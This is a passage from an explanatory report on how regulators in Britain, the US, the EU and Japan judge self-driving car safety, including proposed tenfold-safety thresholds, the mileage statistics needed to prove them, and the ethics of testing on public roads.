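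Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, but nobody has measured the failure rate of careful and competent drivers. If their rate of fatal failures were half the American average, the failure-free test for deaths would require 550 million miles instead of 275 million. Much of the detail depends on secondary legislation, which the government was still preparing when Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* came out in February 2026. Waymo, Wayve and Baidu planned trials in London for 2026, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*.

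The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving. An opinion article in Streetsblog reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless cars obstructing police and other first responders, and later that month said it was speeding up work on the first such standards. On 31 July, the agency also asked for comments by 31 July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, testing and remote assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the American delegate to the UN talks said in January that her government would publish the draft global regulation for comment, but this would not make it American law.

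None of these rules requires an explainable model. The EU regulation comes closest by requiring manufacturers to record the reason for certain events, "as appropriate". A log entry such as "emergency braking: collision risk" could satisfy that requirement without explaining why a network reacted late, and the regulation doesn't require a test of whether the recorded reason was the real cause. In October 2026, however, Japan asked the UN group to consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems, because their decisions are hard to follow or reproduce and accidents are hard to trace to a cause. Japan proposed identifying and then discussing the problems before amending the rules.

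The Streetsblog article argues that regulators need evidence that the car recognises unusual situations, responds safely and lets authorised people intervene, but don't need to see every line of software. This standard is reasonable for situations that a regulator can list and stage. For other situations, approval still depends on the developer's judgement about how well the car generalises, and a faithful explanation would be most useful there.

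### Ten times safer, and never worse anywhere

Most of these rules do not specify an acceptable failure rate. Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation of people who have lost relatives or suffered serious injuries in crashes, proposes one in *Safety First, Always*. Its Gain and Guard Rule would apply before full commercial deployment. The "gain" is at least a tenfold reduction in deaths, injuries and crashes compared with human drivers, averaged over the miles driven in all of a car's permitted domains. The "guard" forbids higher rates than human drivers in any single domain.

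Andrew Miller, who contributed to the proposal, writes in Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) that Waymo already meets the tenfold threshold. Waymo's own figures do not support this if the rule applies to each kind of harm. They show about 19 times fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, but only 5.6 times fewer injury crashes overall. A tenfold reduction would have allowed 102 injury crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, and the fleet had 183. Of these, 88 were front-to-rear crashes, and in most of those another vehicle hit the Waymo. Applying the rule strictly would therefore penalise a company heavily for other people's driving.

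The tenfold threshold also requires more evidence. Showing that a car's death rate is below a tenth of the American average would take 2.75 billion miles without a death, or more than 13 years of driving at Waymo's current pace.

The guard is meant to stop a company from hiding a dangerous neighbourhood or time of night behind a good average. This answers part of Koopman's objection to averages, but it takes far more miles than testing only the average. Suppose a company divides its service into 20 domains with the same human death rate, and its car is 80% safer than human drivers in each. A single test of the average takes 578 million miles, allows two deaths, and gives this car an 87% chance of passing.

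If the company ran that test separately in each of the 20 domains, it would need 11.6 billion miles and have a 6% chance of passing them all. To raise that chance to 80%, it would need to drive about 1.1 billion miles in each domain and allow six deaths in each. The total is about 22 billion miles, almost 40 times as many as the test of the average requires, and Waymo's fleet would need more than a century to drive them.

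A regulator could instead let the car drive in a domain until the record shows that it is worse than human drivers. This puts the risk on the public. In 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about one death. The regulator would have to see at least four deaths over that distance to conclude, at the usual 5% level, that the car was worse. A car twice as deadly would cause that many only 18% of the time.

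Miller proposes judging each domain by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations, which happen often enough to count. If the benchmark is Waymo's figure of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, each of the 20 domains would need only about 3.1 million miles. Waymo's fleet could cover all 20 in less than four months if it divided its miles equally among them. But a domain that gets a thousandth of the miles, such as snow at night, would still take about 15 years. A low injury rate there also would not prove a low death rate.

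Regulators would also need a human benchmark for every domain. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) at Waymo calculated separate human crash rates for freeways and other roads in several cities, using police reports and traffic counts. Comparable figures for heavy rain at night would require data on how many miles people drive in those conditions. Miller suggests that states agree on a list of domains and minimum sample sizes before testing starts, so that a company cannot choose the divisions that make its results look best.

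### Learning on public roads

The people most at risk from an experimental car include pedestrians and cyclists, who never agreed to take part. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a comparison with drug trials. A company whose new cancer drug harms someone can't avoid trial rules by arguing that people would have died of cancer anyway. On this view, a good average safety record doesn't justify using the public as test subjects.

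Others reply that delay also kills people. GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices, warns against letting the pursuit of a perfect record block cars that already improve safety. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared releasing cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over about 30 years, early release saved more lives in every future modelled, in some cases more than half a million more, because the cars were in use sooner and kept improving after release.

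It is hard to know when a car is 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles, or 250 years at Waymo's current pace. Before release, nobody could distinguish this car from one that is 10% more dangerous, whose early release would increase deaths. The model is therefore a good argument against demanding perfection but is little help to a regulator deciding about a particular car. A premature launch may also delay the technology it was meant to speed up. Cruise, for example, ended driverless operation soon after a single badly handled crash. Zipper (2026), writing for Bloomberg CityLab, is likewise sceptical that rules which slow deployment are effectively killing people.

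Families for Safe Streets proposes a compromise with five stages, from simulation to full deployment, in which regulators decide when a company can advance. Miller gives two and four times safer than human drivers as example thresholds for supervised pilots. This approach is more like a drug trial than an open launch is, because more people are exposed only as the evidence grows. Bystanders still can't individually choose whether to take part, which makes it more important that someone other than the developer can stop the trial.

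Suppose a pilot program covers five million miles. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes, and cars twice as safe would have nine or ten. A regulator who stopped the pilot at the fourteenth crash would make the right decision about 90% of the time for either kind of car. If the cars were no better than human drivers, people would have been hurt in up to 14 crashes before the pilot stopped. Five million miles is far too few to measure the death rate, so the decision to expand the pilot would still depend on the safety case for evidence about deaths.
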